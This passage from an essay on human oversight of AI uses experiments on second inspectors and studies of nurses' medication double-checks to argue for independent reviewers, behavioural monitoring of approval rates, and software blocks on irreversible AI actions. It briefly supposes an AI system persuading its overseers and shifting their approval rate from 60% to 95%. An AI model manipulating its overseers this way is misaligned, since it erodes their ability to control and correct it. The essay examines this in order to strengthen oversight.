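Knowing what a colleague has decided can matter too. In an experiment by Cymek, participants, mostly students, searched images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter. Some worked alone, and others were the first or second inspector in a pair. The second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner, which were correct for the first 240 images but missing from all nine targets in the last 80.

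Second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 9 for first inspectors. They found 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets on average, about the same as the 3.2 found by people working alone. Together, the pairs found about six. Pairs did about equally well in a companion experiment in which second inspectors saw no marks.

This is good evidence that a second person is worth having, even one who knows what the first has found. Pairs also raised more false alarms, about 4.3 for each pair compared with 1.6 for each person working alone. But a letter hidden in an image doesn't adapt to the people looking for it, so we can infer little from this result about a system that is trying to persuade both of them. Cymek also describes an earlier study in which participants had several tasks at once, and second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results made much less effort. That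 finding is relevant here because most overseers have other work to do.

An employer could keep errors as independent as possible by hiding the first decision from the second reviewer and having that person work from records the system can't alter. Gaube and colleagues recommend a further layer of oversight, in which people watch how a system behaves over many decisions. Someone in that role, who hasn't heard the model's arguments, might notice that an overseer who used to approve 60% of its requests now approves 95%.

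### When a check becomes a signature

Critics of such procedures can point to hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a drug before the first one gives it. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. Most made the required checks, but the second nurse rarely worked independently of the first, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Without that independence, the second check made little difference to the number or severity of errors.

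*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that second checks had become a way of getting the required signature. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. A review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that two checkers are better than one.

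An overseer who approves 50 sound requests a day has the same reason to cut corners as a nurse double-checking medication. The best objection is that hospitals demand too many checks and make them too hard to do properly. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no available colleague. It recommends focusing the requirement on riskier situations and providing enough staff to meet it. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, from ISMP, an American medication safety institute, defends independent checks but also recommends that hospitals use them judiciously.

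Westbrook and colleagues' observations of nurses offer some support for this reply. Errors were fewer and less serious when nurses double-checked a drug without being required to. Nurses who ask for a second opinion may be more careful anyway, so the check may not explain all of the difference. Still, it seems sensible for an AI company to reserve its second reviewer for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or giving a system new access, and to have software block those actions until both reviewers have decided.

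Critics also raise a harder objection, that procedures can't settle new questions. A checklist written last year can't establish whether a new kind of plan is safe. However, a procedure can determine what happens while people are unsure. The system waits while someone with different expertise reviews the plan, and the plan is refused if any question remains unanswered. Reactor operators have a similar rule, which is to cool the core whatever has gone wrong.

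Overseers can use such a rule wherever stopping is safe, and Article 14 requires that a high-risk system be able to halt in a safe state. But halting a system may leave urgent work undone. If a hospital relies on a model to decide which patients need attention first, switching it off could harm patients, just as following its advice could. Unless the hospital has kept enough staff who can do the job without the model, the overseer will have to judge whether its advice is sound, under pressure and perhaps alone.
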